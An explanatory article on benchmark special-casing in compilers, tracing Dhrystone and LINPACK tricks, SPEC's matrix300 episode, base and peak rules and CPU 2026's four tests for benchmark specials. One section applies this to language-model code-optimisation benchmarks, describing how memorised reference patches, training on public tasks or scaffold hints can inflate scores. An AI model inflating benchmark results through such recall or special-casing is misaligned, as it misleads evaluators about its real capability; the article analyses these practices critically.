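# Benchmark special-casing, SPEC's base and peak rules, and whether such rules could work for language-model code-optimisation benchmarks

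## What is benchmark special-casing, and when is tuning to a benchmark fair?

Benchmark special-casing means making a product do better on a benchmark in a way that does not carry over to other work. A benchmark is a fixed piece of work and a way of measuring how fast or how well a system does it, so that people can compare systems. Computer makers advertise their benchmark scores and buyers use them to choose machines, so a maker gains from a higher score even if the customer's own programs run no faster.

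Much of the history concerns compilers, which translate the source code that programmers write, in a language such as C or FORTRAN, into the instructions that a processor executes. Many different sequences of instructions give the same answers, and some run far faster than others. An optimisation is a change that a compiler makes to get a faster sequence, such as deleting a calculation whose result nothing uses or handling several numbers with one instruction. A flag is any setting that tells a compiler how to translate. The common flag -O turns on a standard set of optimisations. Other flags control particular optimisations, which may speed up one program and slow down another.

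### SPEC and the geometric mean

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit founded in 1988. Its members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. Its processor benchmark, SPEC CPU 2026, contains 52 programs in four suites, including a chess engine, a Python interpreter and a model of the atmosphere. SPEC distributes the programs as source code, so anyone testing a machine must choose a compiler and its flags, and the score reflects those choices as well as the processor.

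For each program, SPEC divides the running time on a fixed reference machine by the running time on the machine being tested. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello, so a machine that takes 2,956 seconds gets a ratio of 12.7. The overall score for a suite of *n* programs is the geometric mean of their ratios, which is the *n*th root of the ratios' product.

Suppose a suite has three programs, with ratios of 2, 4 and 8. Their product is 64, so the score is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If the vendor doubles the speed of the first program, the ratios become 4, 4 and 8, their product is 128 and the score rises to 5.04. Doubling the speed of the third program instead gives 2, 4 and 16, which have the same product and so the same score. (An ordinary average would rise from 4.67 to 5.33 in the first case and to 7.33 in the second.) Because the geometric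 mean gives the same credit for doubling the speed of any program, the vendor can raise the score most easily by working on whichever program is easiest to speed up. Making one program out of *n* run *g* times as fast multiplies the score by the *n*th root of *g*.

A single program can noticeably change a benchmark's overall score. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compares two releases of LLVM, a widely used compiler, on SPEC's suite of 14 integer programs. On an Intel machine, one program, sealcrypto, ran almost 63% faster with the newer release, most of the others hardly changed, and the overall score rose by about 4%. The overall score is a geometric mean, so sealcrypto alone raised it by about 3.6% (the fourteenth root of 1.63 is 1.036), which is most of the gain.

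### Why published programs invite tuning

An engineer who has the test programs, their inputs and the expected answers can find exactly which lines take the most time and work on those. Benchmarks are meant to encourage some of this tuning. The AMD engineers Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya (2026) write in *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor* that the workloads used for evaluation partly shape every generation of processor design. Publishing the tests also lets competitors and customers repeat a measurement, which they could not do with a secret test.

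Using a benchmark changes what it measures, because people tune for it. John Mashey, an engineer who helped found SPEC, wrote in December 1996 that particles do not try to go faster because somebody is watching, whereas benchmarks get more tuning as they get more attention. He made the remark in a series of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, that began with his *gcc as benchmark?* (1995) and continued into 1997. In Mashey's account, benchmarks "degrade" in proportion to the effort people spend on them, so a score that once predicted how other programs would run becomes a worse predictor over time.

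### Mashey's seven practices

On 8 January 1996, Mashey posted a list of things people do to benchmarks, ordered from sensible to dubious to dishonest. Any user can do the first two, but the other five require control of the compiler or other system software.

1. Run the benchmark with -O or some other simple set of optimisations. Many people build their own programs this way.
2. Measure where the program spends its time, try many flags, and rewrite the code if the benchmark's rules permit it. Some customers with heavy computing needs really do work like this.
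3. Use the benchmark to find weak spots in the compiler's basic output, and fix them. Mashey thought this good, especially where the fixes help programs in general.
4. Add a new optimisation behind a flag. Cautious users can leave it off, and the vendor may later make it part of -O. In the worse cases the flag makes sense for one benchmark only, and such flags pile up.
5. Add an optimisation aimed precisely at the benchmark, with little use anywhere else.
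6. Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself, by comparing the source text with a stored string or by checking the file name. The output is correct, but nobody expects any other program to set the optimisation off.
7. Add a targeted optimisation that produces wrong code, which the benchmark happens not to expose.

As an example of the last of these, Mashey recalled a compiler from the days of Motorola's MC68010 processor. It made the Dhrystone benchmark run fast by relying on text strings starting at convenient memory addresses. If someone changed Dhrystone so that a string started elsewhere, which the language permits, the compiler still produced the same instructions and the program crashed.

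### The thirty-character string

Dhrystone was also the target in Mashey's best-known example. Reinhold Weicker of Siemens published it in 1984 as a small synthetic program, which imitates the mix of operations in real software without doing anything useful. The C version repeatedly copies a 30-character string, which takes up 31 bytes including the zero byte that marks its end. C doesn't store a string's length, so the standard copying function, strcpy, must generally check for that zero byte as it copies.

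One compiler for Intel's i860 processor padded the string to 32 bytes and placed both the string and its destination at addresses divisible by at least eight. It then replaced the whole copying loop, including the search for the zero byte, with four instructions, two that each loaded 16 bytes and two that each stored 16 bytes.

The effect was large because Dhrystone spends much of its running time on strings. In *Understanding Variations in Dhrystone Performance*, Weicker (1989) measured 23% of the running time in the string functions on one older computer, and cited 34% from the chip company MIPS for its R3000 processor. If a copy takes a quarter of the running time and is changed to take almost no time, the score rises by about a third. Mashey estimated that the i860's Dhrystone results were 30 to 40% higher than one would have expected.

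The compiler broke nothing, but real programs copy strings of many lengths, and the compiler usually has only a pointer, an address that does not indicate the string's length. In those cases it cannot use the shortcut. Mashey called the trick legal and the results "pretty irrelevant to anything".

Rivals noticed the i860's scores at the time. Intel's figure in March 1989 was 82,900 Dhrystones per second at 40 MHz. An engineer at Sun scaled up the result of the rather similar R3000, got 67,680, and asked where the extra 22% came from. Price (1989), in *i860 Dhrystones*, replied from MIPS that the R3000 could reach 82,800 on the same scaling with heavier optimisation and string routines in assembly language. He added that such a number was beyond the spirit of the benchmark. Price and Mashey both worked for a competitor, so their view of Intel should be treated with some caution. Price's figures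 for MIPS's own machine are harder to dismiss. The same 25 MHz processor, with the same compiler release, scored from 32,600 to 51,800 depending on the flags and the string routines.

### The name in the source code

Mashey's example of recognising the benchmark itself involves LINPACK, which times a computer as it solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra compiles the results. For the version with 100 equations, the rules in *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* forbid any change to the FORTRAN code, "not even to the comments". That code begins by printing a request to send the results to Dongarra at a postal address, so every copy that follows the rules contains his name.

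A FORTRAN compiler, which Mashey did not identify, exploited this by searching the source code for "DONGARRA". If it found the name, it treated the program as LINPACK and emitted perfect code for it. The trigger had nothing to do with the arithmetic, so deleting the name would have ended the special treatment even if every equation stayed the same. A compiler that checked only the name could also have mistranslated an unrelated program that happened to print it. This is an anecdote, though from a well-placed witness.

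### General improvements and recognisers

From the outside, special-casing can look like ordinary progress. In the early 1980s people timed tiny programs that computed results and never used them. Better compilers later deleted the useless work, and the programs finished almost at once. Much the same happened to the first version of Dhrystone, and an equally general technique for rearranging matrix calculations undermined matrix300, an early SPEC program. Mashey counted none of this as gaming, because the same optimisations help other software. The remedy was a better benchmark. In *Dhrystone Benchmark*, Weicker (1988) made version 2 print its main variables at the end so that a compiler could no longer treat them as unused.

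The important distinction is between a general improvement that a benchmark prompted, which also speeds up other programs with the same trait, and a recogniser that only the benchmark triggers, which does not. An engineer may have found the general improvement by studying a benchmark for months, but that does not make it any worse. The size of a gain does not show which kind of change produced it. Sealcrypto ran between 63% and 129% faster on the three machines that ServeTheHome tested, and the site could not tell which of LLVM's dozens of changes was responsible.

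### Why people disagree about the boundary

Weicker and Mashey judged the same string copy differently. Weicker pointed out that the string in Dhrystone is a constant, so the compiler can see its length, and that Pascal compilers routinely use such information. Weicker argued that C compilers should be free to do the same if and only if it is safe. In Dhrystone's string comparison, however, the strings reach the function as parameters, so a compiler that assumed anything about their length or alignment would be wrong, even if Dhrystone still ran. Weicker also rejected any "Dhrystone switch", a flag that produces code which may fail in other programs.

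Weicker judges an optimisation by whether it is correct, and Mashey by whether it is useful on programs outside the benchmark. An optimisation that is always correct but hardly ever applicable therefore passes Weicker's test and fails Mashey's. Mashey's test seems better for a buyer who wants to predict how other programs will run, but it is harder to apply because someone has to examine those programs.

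A benchmark's owner may also forbid a general-purpose optimisation. Weicker's ground rules for Dhrystone ban procedure merging, in which a compiler replaces a call to a short procedure with the procedure's body. Real programs benefit from merging, but Dhrystone was meant to contain a typical share of procedure calls, and merging would remove them.

It can be hard to decide whether an optimisation is general enough. Mashey conceded that there was a "fuzzy line" in an exchange with another poster, Cliff Click, about eqntott, a SPEC program whose optimisation Click regarded as a narrow case of a respectable technique. SPEC's current run rules, which govern how its benchmarks are built, run and reported, ban any "benchmark special", meaning an optimisation tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. "Reasonably" leaves room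 for argument, and SPEC acknowledges that edge cases may exist and reserves the right to review them.

A dispute from March 2026 shows how awkward such cases can be. Intel had released a Binary Optimization Tool, which rewrites instructions in compiled programs. Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* (2026) reports that the tool raised some individual scores in the company's Geekbench 6 benchmark by up to 40%, and overall scores by up to 8%. Geekbench was the only application the tool supported that was not a game, according to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*. Primate Labs found in tests that the tool identifies programs by checksum, a number computed from a file's contents, and then substitutes faster instructions, according to TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement*. Intel replied that the tool skips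 no work, as reported in TweakTown's *Intel's new iBOT utility triggers benchmark validity warnings*.

Matching a checksum is very similar to searching for "DONGARRA". But the tool's underlying method, profiling a program in the laboratory and improving its instructions, also works on other software. Intel has since added more games, and people who play them may benefit. A Geekbench score obtained with the tool is still a poor guide to the performance of any program that is not on Intel's list.

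### The same question for language models

A language model learns from large amounts of text, including source code, and produces text. A code-optimisation benchmark gives the model working code and scores it on making that code faster while keeping it correct. The harness, the software that runs the benchmark, checks the answers and measures the time, often against a reference solution such as an expert's patch. If the tasks and reference solutions are public, they can end up in the model's training data. A developer can also train on them deliberately, or write hints into the scaffold, the prompts and tools through which the model works. A high score may then come from skill at speeding up code or from recall of how somebody once sped up these particular programs, so Mashey's question about usefulness elsewhere still applies. It is harder to answer for a language model because a memorised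 patch is spread across the model's numerical weights and may have got there without anyone intending it, whereas somebody wrote the check for "DONGARRA" and another engineer could find it in the compiler.

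## Why did SPEC separate base results from peak results?

SPEC separated base from peak results because vendors were choosing compiler flags for each program individually, which few of their customers would take the trouble to do. In June 1994 it introduced "baseline" results, now called base, which showed what a machine could do with one common set of flags. Vendors could still report results tuned for each program, now called peak, alongside them. A different problem had already appeared in SPEC's first set of benchmarks, where a single program distorted the overall score.

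### Matrix300 and the cache

SPEC released that first set, later named SPEC89, in October 1989. It had four C programs that worked mainly with whole numbers and six FORTRAN programs that worked with floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. The overall score, SPECmark, was the geometric mean of all ten ratios, with a VAX 11/780 minicomputer as the reference machine. Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* lists SPEC's reasons for using the geometric mean, including that it is "relatively immune to performance variation on individual benchmarks". Results on Matrix300 soon showed that this immunity was limited.

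Matrix300 multiplied matrices (grids of numbers) with 300 rows and 300 columns. To get each entry of the product, a computer multiplies the 300 numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adds the results. The product has 90,000 entries, so each matrix multiplication takes 27 million ordinary multiplications. The program spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, according to a textbook supplement, *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*. SPEC had included Matrix300 to exercise the computer's memory system.

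Processors multiply numbers much faster than they can fetch them from main memory, so they keep recently used numbers in a cache, a small and fast memory. The best-known matrix300 results come from the IBM Powerstation 550. *SPECmark table* (DiMarco, 1995) lists its data cache as 64 kilobytes, while one of matrix300's matrices takes up about 720 kilobytes. If the computer works through the first matrix row by row, it needs the whole second matrix for every row. By the time it reaches the end of the second matrix, newer numbers have replaced the beginning in the cache, so it has to fetch the second matrix from main memory 300 times.

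Cache blocking avoids most of this by dividing the matrices into smaller squares. Three squares of 50 by 50 numbers, one from each input matrix and one from the product, take up 60 kilobytes and fit in the cache together. The computer does all the multiplications for two input squares before fetching others, so it uses each number it fetches in 50 multiplications. It still does 27 million multiplications in total, but it fetches the second matrix six times instead of 300. This count is simplified, because real caches fetch several neighbouring numbers at once.

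KAP, a preprocessor from Kuck & Associates, could reorganise a program in this way automatically by rewriting its FORTRAN source code before compilation. Case wrote in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released* (September 1992) that KAP could improve the matrix300 ratio by a factor of five or more. Slater put the gain at up to a factor of ten in *The Trouble with Benchmarks* (1992).

The Powerstation 550 figures, from two SPEC reports in late 1991, compare an ordinary compiler with an enhanced one that did blocking. The enhanced compiler made almost no difference to eight of the ten programs. It made matrix300 more than nine times as fast, raising its ratio to 729.8, while the ratios of the other nine programs ran from just over 30 to just over 140. The other program that gained was nasa7, a collection of seven short calculations typical of NASA's work. The testers gave the enhanced compiler special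 flags only for matrix300 and nasa7.

### What one program did to the score

Making one program out of ten run five times as fast multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of 5, a gain of about 17%. A ninefold speed-up raises it by about 25%. Vendors also quoted a separate floating-point score, SPECfp89, which covered only the six FORTRAN programs. A fivefold speed-up of matrix300 raised that score by 31%, and a ninefold one by 44%.

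SPEC's next set of benchmarks, SPEC92, omitted matrix300. Slater reported that IBM's top system scored 160.9 on SPECfp89 but only 93.6 on SPECfp92, and he attributed such drops mainly to the removal of matrix300. But undoing even a tenfold gain on one program out of six would only lower 160.9 to about 110, so other differences between the two suites must account for the rest of the fall.

Vendors quoted the figures that favoured them. IBM's press releases highlighted the system's SPECmark of 100.3, although its integer score was below 50. Sun quoted only SPEC92 figures for its new SPARCstation 10. Slater praised this, but pointed out that Sun had never raised its matrix300 score as much as its rivals had, and so looked better in a suite without that benchmark.

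### Why matrix300 was not a case of cheating

Engineers who followed this closely did not see it as cheating. Mashey did not count it as gaming, and Case called the optimisation legitimate and useful in many environments. Case (1995), in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92*, added that the KAP results were meaningful to sites that did a lot of similar work.

Case objected to the program's weight in the SPECmark. A tenth of the score depended on one line of code, so it overstated what blocking would do for most customers' programs. Blocking was a general technique, but the testers also used special flags to switch it on only where it helped, and a customer would have had to work out which of their own programs would benefit.

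SPEC responded in January 1992 by changing the programs. SPEC92 had six integer and 14 floating-point programs. By then, some machines finished matrix300 in under six seconds, and its input numbers were written into the source code, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer before the program ran. All the SPEC92 programs read their input from files instead. SPEC also stopped combining integer and floating-point results into one score. Making one program five times faster raised the 14-program floating-point score by 12%, but it still raised the six-program integer score by 31%.

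### A different list of flags for every program

The new suites let vendors choose flags for each program separately. By December 1993, one vendor was compiling a single SPECfp92 program with 18 different settings, and it used a different list of settings for each of the 20 programs. Some vendors' flags specified which routines the compiler should copy into the code that called them, and finding the right routines took a long search. Other flags made the compiler assume things about the code that it had not checked, and a wrong assumption could make a program crash or give wrong answers.

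Critics objected that most users had neither the time nor the expertise for this kind of hand-tuning, and just turned on general optimisation. The scores also didn't show which compilers needed a lot of tuning to perform well, which buyers might care about.

Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had adopted parts of a Hewlett-Packard proposal to curb the more arcane compiler optimisations. SPEC's steering committee made the decision in January 1994, and baseline results began that June (SPEC FAQ, 1995). Weicker, who wrote Dhrystone, and Jeff Reilly, an engineer at Intel, explained the detailed rules in SPEC's newsletter.

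SPEC wanted baseline results to represent what "a not so sophisticated user would achieve". It expected vendors to endorse the baseline flags for any customer who wanted good performance. SPEC's page about the 1992 benchmarks more bluntly called the rules an attempt to limit the use of "esoteric compiler technology" on a generally applicable benchmark. These explanations concern how people compile programs, and there is no good reason to think matrix300, which SPEC had dropped two years earlier, was the cause.

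### Why SPEC kept both numbers

SPEC could have abolished tuned results altogether, as it did in 1994 for its file-server benchmark, where it decided that any non-baseline result would confuse customers.

The argument for keeping them was stronger for processors, because some developers do tune their compiler flags. Case described developers who use every tool available to find the best combination of flags, and others who compile with only -O, perhaps because they have to support many kinds of machine. SPEC accepted that it could not match how everyone uses a compiler, so it offered two reference points.

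Base and peak results could differ considerably. In DiMarco's table from June 1995, which he compiled largely from vendors' announcements and did not verify, Digital's 600 5/266 has an integer score of 265.9 at baseline and 288.6 with tuning, a difference of 9%. Its floating-point scores are 362.6 and 428.8, a difference of 18%. On one Siemens Nixdorf PC, tuning added only 3% to the integer score. A buyer who saw only tuned scores could not tell how much of a machine's lead came from the choice of flags.

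Many buyers probably saw only tuned scores. From June 1994, according to SPEC's FAQ, reports had to include baseline results. But Tech Monitor reported that SPEC had backed away from making vendors disclose them alongside the ordinary scores, and asked only that they be "available". It also quoted a newsletter, *Benchpress*, which at the end of 1994 had found no vendor that gave baseline figures in its press releases and product materials. Digital must have released some, because DiMarco credits the company for baseline figures from July and August 1994, but his baseline table has only 27 entries, from four manufacturers, and none from IBM, Silicon Graphics or Intel.

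### The rules for CPU95

SPEC tightened the rules in 1995 with its next benchmarks, CPU95. Baseline results were "now mandatory" in every report, according to SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, and peak results were optional. But under the run rules (SPEC, 1994; revised September 1995), vendors could still publish only the higher peak result outside SPEC's newsletter, as long as they supplied the baseline result on request.

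For a baseline result, the tester had to compile all the programs of one language in a suite with the same compiler and the same flags in the same order, and could use no more than four optimisation options. SPEC called four a "known arbitrary cut-off" and said it had picked a limit to discourage unmanageably long and arcane compiler instructions.

SPEC also had rules for what counted towards this arbitrary limit. If a vendor put three optimisations in a list behind one flag, they counted as three. Preprocessor options, libraries of ready-made routines and options for the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into a finished program, also counted. Flags that a program needed to run on a particular system did not count. Feedback-directed optimisation, in which the tester compiles a program, runs it on a training input and compiles it again using data from that run, counted as one option.

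Baseline also excluded assertion flags, which SPEC allowed in peak results. A programmer uses these flags to promise the compiler something it has not established from the code, such as that two pointers never refer to the same place in memory. The compiler can then produce faster code, but a legal program that breaks the promise may crash or give wrong answers.

SPEC's *IBM RISC System/6000 Scalable POWERparallel Systems*, a result from October 1995, gives the floating-point throughput of a 48-processor machine under both sets of rules. For the baseline, IBM used the same four options for all ten programs: an optimisation level, a processor type, a setting for faster floating-point arithmetic and a mathematics library. For peak, IBM used feedback-directed optimisation for every program and a separate list of flags for each. The software included the KAP preprocessor, and preprocessor settings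 appear only in the peak lists.

The overall score rose 11%, from 4,033 to 4,491. Applu gained 30%, but tomcatv ran 2% slower with its own list of flags than with the common four.

SPEC also replaced many of the programs. Eqntott, for example, took only about three seconds on the fastest machines, and compiler writers had learned to target it. Reilly (1995), in *SPEC Discusses the History & Reasoning Behind SPEC95*, explained that SPEC hoped improvements made for a benchmark would help other programs, but feared that competition would make those improvements specific to the test. SPEC intended frequent new suites to encourage general improvements.

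Requiring common flags and limiting them to four could restrain the person running the benchmark, but it did much less to restrain compiler developers. A developer could make the ordinary -O flag turn on code that recognised one SPEC program, and this would use only one of the four options. SPEC therefore had a separate rule, for both baseline and peak, that every optimisation had to improve performance for a class of programs larger than a single SPEC benchmark or suite.

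## What do SPEC's current rules allow in base and in peak?

SPEC's current rules, much as in 1995, require common flags for a base result and allow different flags for each program in a peak result. The rule against optimisations that help only SPEC's own programs has changed more. It now includes a definition and four tests, and it applies to both base and peak.

The current rules are those for CPU 2026, which SPEC (2026) released on 5 May 2026. SPEC chose 38 applications from more than 70 candidates and turned them into 52 benchmark programs, because many of the applications come in two versions. The SPECspeed suites run one copy of each program and measure how long it takes, while the SPECrate suites run several copies at once and measure how much work the machine completes per unit of time. Each kind has an integer suite and a floating-point suite, with 12 to 14 programs per suite. Every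 suite has its own base and peak scores.

SPEC defines a flag as any means of choosing how source code becomes an executable program, including environment variables and choices made when installing the compiler. A tester (the person or company running the benchmark) therefore cannot avoid the flag rules by moving a setting somewhere else.

### The settings a tester may choose

| | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
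| Flags | Same flags, in the same order, for all programs of one language in a suite | Separate choice for each program |
| Feedback-directed optimisation | No | Yes, with the training input only |
| Assertion flags | No, apart from a promise that the code follows the language standard | Yes |
| Vendor's library in place of a program's own standard matrix or Fourier-transform routines | No | Yes |
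| Number of copies or threads | One choice for the whole suite | Separate choice for each program |
| Benchmark specials | No | No |
| Must a result on SPEC's website include this score? | Yes | No |

The base rules apply separately to each language and each suite. In one of SPEC's examples, a tester compiles the C++ code in the floating-point speed suite with -O3 and the FORTRAN code with -O4, but uses -O5 for FORTRAN in the floating-point rate suite. If a program contains both languages, each part gets the setting for its own language. Programs in the same language and suite must also share a compiler, linker, libraries and any tool that optimises the program after linking.

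Some programs need a special setting to run on a particular machine, such as one that specifies the order in which the processor stores a number's bytes. These settings, called portability flags, may differ between programs even in base. SPEC's CPU committee must approve them, and it normally refuses any that a program does not need in order to build and run correctly.

Base is meant to show the performance available to a user who cares about speed but does not want to tune individual programs, prepare training inputs or set up a multi-pass build. That is why it now excludes feedback-directed optimisation, which the CPU95 baseline allowed as one of its four options. SPEC has also dropped the four-option limit.

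Because base requires common settings, one program can prevent a tester from using a flag on every other program in the same language. For example, a tester may use a flag that tells the compiler to assume the code follows the language standard, but only if every program in that language is compiled with it and still produces correct answers. SPEC's programs come from real applications, and some use popular practices that the standard does not permit. If the flag breaks one of these programs, the tester has to drop it for every program in that language in base, but could keep it for the others in peak.

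Peak allows feedback-directed optimisation, in which the compiler uses data from a run of the program to optimise it, but that run must use SPEC's training input. Each program comes with a small test input, a training input and a larger reference input, and only the reference run counts towards the score. The training run can show the compiler which parts of the program are busiest, or which way a decision usually goes, and the tester may repeat the cycle of building and running several times. SPEC's tools select the training input automatically. If the compiler could use data from the reference run, it could fit the program to the exact input used for scoring.

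Even in peak, a flag must not contain the name of a benchmark's source file, variable or subroutine. In the early 1990s, some vendors used flags that listed which routines to inline, meaning to copy into the code that called them. A tester can still ask for more inlining in one program than in another, but cannot tell the compiler which of SPEC's routines to inline.

Every legal base result is also legal as a peak result, and SPEC lets testers publish a base score as the peak score, for one program or for a whole suite. Identical base and peak scores therefore do not show that tuning made no difference, because the tester may not have tried any.

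### Why the ban on benchmark specials is a separate rule

SPEC bans benchmark specials in both base and peak results. The ban is one of several requirements that apply to every "performance method" in either kind of result, a term that covers hardware as well as software. Each method must also generate correct code for programs beyond SPEC's own, and its vendor must recommend it for some wider class of programs, support it, document it and make it generally available. The only extra requirement for base is that the method be safe, which SPEC normally takes to mean that the compiler implements the language correctly.

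Base and peak differ in the settings that a tester chooses, and the ban applies to what the compiler does with those settings. As in 1995, a recogniser switched on by an ordinary flag such as -O3 would satisfy the rule on common flags, so only the ban rules it out.

SPEC allows a tester to spend weeks trying combinations of flags on one program, even if the resulting list suits no other program. SPEC calls this "flag mining" and says it does not count as forbidden advance knowledge of the benchmark. The rules restrict feedback-directed optimisation to the training input, but they do not restrict flag mining in this way. Testers can mine flags for both base and peak, but in base they must find one list that works well across all the programs in a language, while peak allows a different list for each program.

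This distinction seems sensible. The search finds flags that switch on optimisations, each of which has to be acceptable in its own right, and anyone can read the list of flags and try them. A customer with one important program could run the same kind of search, but would gain nothing from compiler code that recognises a benchmark.

SPEC's definition of a benchmark special also covers "magic numbers", which are fixed values that a compiler uses to make decisions. For example, a compiler might copy a routine into the code that calls it only if the routine has fewer than 120 instructions. Rules like this are ordinary, but an engineer could have picked 120 because an important routine in a SPEC program has 119.

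For compilers, SPEC defines a performance method as a single optimisation with the minimum it needs to work independently, including its checks that a change is legal and worthwhile. This makes specials harder to hide, because a vendor can't justify a recogniser by putting it in a large component that also improves ordinary loops.

### The four tests

SPEC calls Tests A and B objective and Tests C and D subjective. It normally treats a method that meets only Test A as a special, and one that meets only Test B as not a special. If a method meets both or neither, SPEC's committee considers Tests C and D.

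A method meets Test A if someone demonstrates any one of three things:

1. It detects a signature, and SPEC-specific information such as a name, file path or symbol triggers it.
2. The compiler contains parts of a SPEC program's source code, inputs or outputs, or a stored copy of the intermediate form into which the compiler translates the program. A stored intermediate form of the real application counts too.
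3. It depends on information that somebody could only have obtained from a SPEC benchmark before compiling it.

CPU 2026 includes versions of the SQLite database and the Stockfish chess engine. Without the mention of the real application, a vendor might have stored the compiler's intermediate form of the public SQLite code and said that it had not used SPEC's copy.

Test A does not forbid a program from checking the hardware as it runs, for instance to find out how the cache is organised. It also does not forbid using mathematical identities, such as the fact that multiplying a number by one leaves it unchanged.

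For Test B, someone has to find at least one independently written piece of real-world code that the method speeds up by more than 1.75%. They run it ten times with the method on and ten times with it off, then compare the medians so that one unusually slow or fast run doesn't decide the result. If the median is 100 seconds with the method off, it must be below about 98.3 seconds with the method on. SPEC's rules also require a tester to publish a new result if they learn that a finished product will score more than 1.75% lower than the pre-release system.

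The code must come from a widely used, production-quality program that does meaningful work, but it may be any part of that program. If the tester times only a part, that part must process data that the full program would pass to it. SPEC must also be able to inspect the source code, build scripts and inputs.

Test B is still easy to meet. An optimisation would pass if it made one program in a 14-program suite run 60% faster and, outside the suite, made one loop in one application run 2% faster. If that loop took a tenth of the application's running time, the whole application would run about 0.2% faster, while the SPEC score would rise by about 3.4%. But requiring similar gains inside and outside the suite would penalise general techniques that happen to suit a benchmark especially well. Cache blocking, for example, sped up matrix300 enormously because that program did almost nothing except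 multiply matrices.

A method that fails Test B is not necessarily a special, because a suitable independent program may exist that no one has found. This is one reason for the subjective tests.

Test C lists signs that a method special-cases a benchmark. Its conditions may be so specific that a real program would not reasonably meet them, it may not reasonably work or be triggered in a real program, or it may be too specific to make a real program faster.

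Test D lists signs that a method is not a special:

- It applies across a common class of real programs, even if the best settings vary between them.
- It works on significantly different pieces of code, which may include other SPEC programs.
- It gives more than 1.75% on any program at all. A real program is the best evidence, and a small test written for the purpose is the weakest.
- Any magic number in it is close to the best value for at least one real program.
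- A community compiler has accepted it. SPEC means an open-source compiler with many contributors, public tracking of problems and support mainly from its community.

Accepting the last of these as evidence makes some sense, because people outside the vendor have read the code and agreed to maintain it. But they may not have measured its effect on other programs. For example, sealcrypto became faster between two releases of LLVM, an open-source compiler. The cause is unknown, but LLVM had already accepted the code responsible, so this indicator would count in favour of the speed-up. ServeTheHome remarked that every generation of SPEC CPU tends to have one program that compilers make massively faster.

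The committee may also review edge cases where the test results conflict with the definition, so "objective" is a better description of how people gather evidence for A and B than of the final decision.

### A recogniser that looks for a function's name

Suppose a SPEC program spends most of its time in a function called relax_grid. A vendor's engineers write a very fast version by hand, and the compiler substitutes it wherever it finds a function with that name.

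The substitution clearly meets Test A, because a symbol from a SPEC program triggers it. It almost certainly fails Test B, because an independent program would trigger it only by happening to use the same name. That program's relax_grid would probably do something slightly different, and the substitution would then produce wrong answers. The method is therefore a benchmark special, and neither a base nor a peak result may use it. Having the tester put the name in a flag would not make it allowed, because SPEC forbids that too.

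Names do not always cause this problem. The string-copying function strcpy, which mattered a lot in Dhrystone, is part of the C standard, so every C programmer can use it. SPEC lets testers choose faster versions of such standard functions even in base. In peak, it also lets a vendor's library replace certain widely used matrix and Fourier-transform routines by name. The faster versions help any program that calls those routines.

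The engineers might instead remove the name and have the compiler recognise the function by its structure. If they store the compiler's intermediate form of the function and look for a match, they still meet Test A. If they write a looser description by hand, such as five nested loops over arrays of particular sizes, its origin is harder to prove. If neither Test A nor Test B is demonstrated, the committee would have to decide under Tests C and D whether any real program is likely to contain such loops.

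SPEC has a similar rule for systems that optimise a program while it runs. They may adapt to a program during a run, but they must not carry information about that particular program into the next run. Testers run each benchmark two or three times with the same inputs, so a system that remembered the first run could do much better on the next. In SPEC's extreme example, the system recognises the program and its inputs and simply prints the answer. Systems also must not recognise a program by its file name, size, checksum or symbols. Primate Labs found that Intel's Binary Optimization Tool recognised programs by checksum. A tool that singled out SPEC programs in this way would meet Test A, whatever it did for games.

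### Cache blocking

A compiler that does cache blocking, the technique that sped up matrix300, looks for a certain pattern of loops and divides the matrices into squares sized to suit the cache. It needs no name or code from SPEC, and it may take account of the hardware, so it does not meet Test A.

For Test B, the vendor could take an independent engineering program that multiplies large matrices and time it with blocking on and off. A gain of more than 1.75% seems very likely. Blocking would then not be a benchmark special, even if it made a SPEC program nine times as fast.

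In the matrix300 results from 1991, the testers used the blocking flags only for the two programs that gained from them. SPEC's current rules would allow this only in peak. For base, the testers would have to use the flags for every FORTRAN program in the suite and accept any slowdown in the others, or the vendor would have to improve the compiler so that it could determine automatically when blocking was worthwhile. That improvement would also help customers who just turned on ordinary optimisation.

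Blocking could become a special if the compiler did it only for matrices with exactly 300 rows and 300 columns. Under SPEC's definition, the check for 300 is part of the optimisation, so the vendor could no longer rely on the benefits of blocking in general and would need an independent program with matrices of that size. Such a program might exist, since 300 is a round number, and the optimisation might then meet Test B. A critic could reply under Test A that the vendor knew to look for 300 only because of the benchmark. If the critic demonstrated this, the committee would have to weigh the very narrow condition against whatever benefit the vendor had shown.

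### What changed from CPU 2017

Most of the current base and peak rules are nearly the same as those for CPU 2017. The CPU 2017 rules required common flags in base, excluded feedback-directed optimisation and assertion flags from base, and allowed separate flags for each program in peak (SPEC, 2020).

The older rules had no definition of a benchmark special and none of the four tests. Under them, a published result carried an "implicit claim" that its methods were mature and improved performance for programs beyond SPEC's own. The tester had to be able to make a "credible public claim" that some class of real applications might benefit. SPEC admitted that it was sometimes hard to draw an exact line between legitimate optimisations and ones that exclusively targeted its benchmarks. SPEC had only this wording to apply when it ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler. That ruling led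 it to invalidate about 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*.

The new rules replace arguments about credibility with things people can check, at least in the clearer cases. A rival can search the compiler for a name from a SPEC program, and a vendor can publish timings for another application. But the new wording may be easier to satisfy in one respect. The old rules required a method to improve performance for a class of programs, whereas one piece of code in one program can be enough for Test B. Vendors must still recommend the method for a wider class, but their recommendation doesn't show that it improves performance there.

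### How SPEC enforces the rules

SPEC has no independent auditor for its processor benchmarks and openly assumes in its rules that the tester is honest. Its tools build the programs, check the answers and record the settings. But SPEC (2026) warns in its fair use rules that the tools cannot enforce every requirement, so a score they print may not be compliant.

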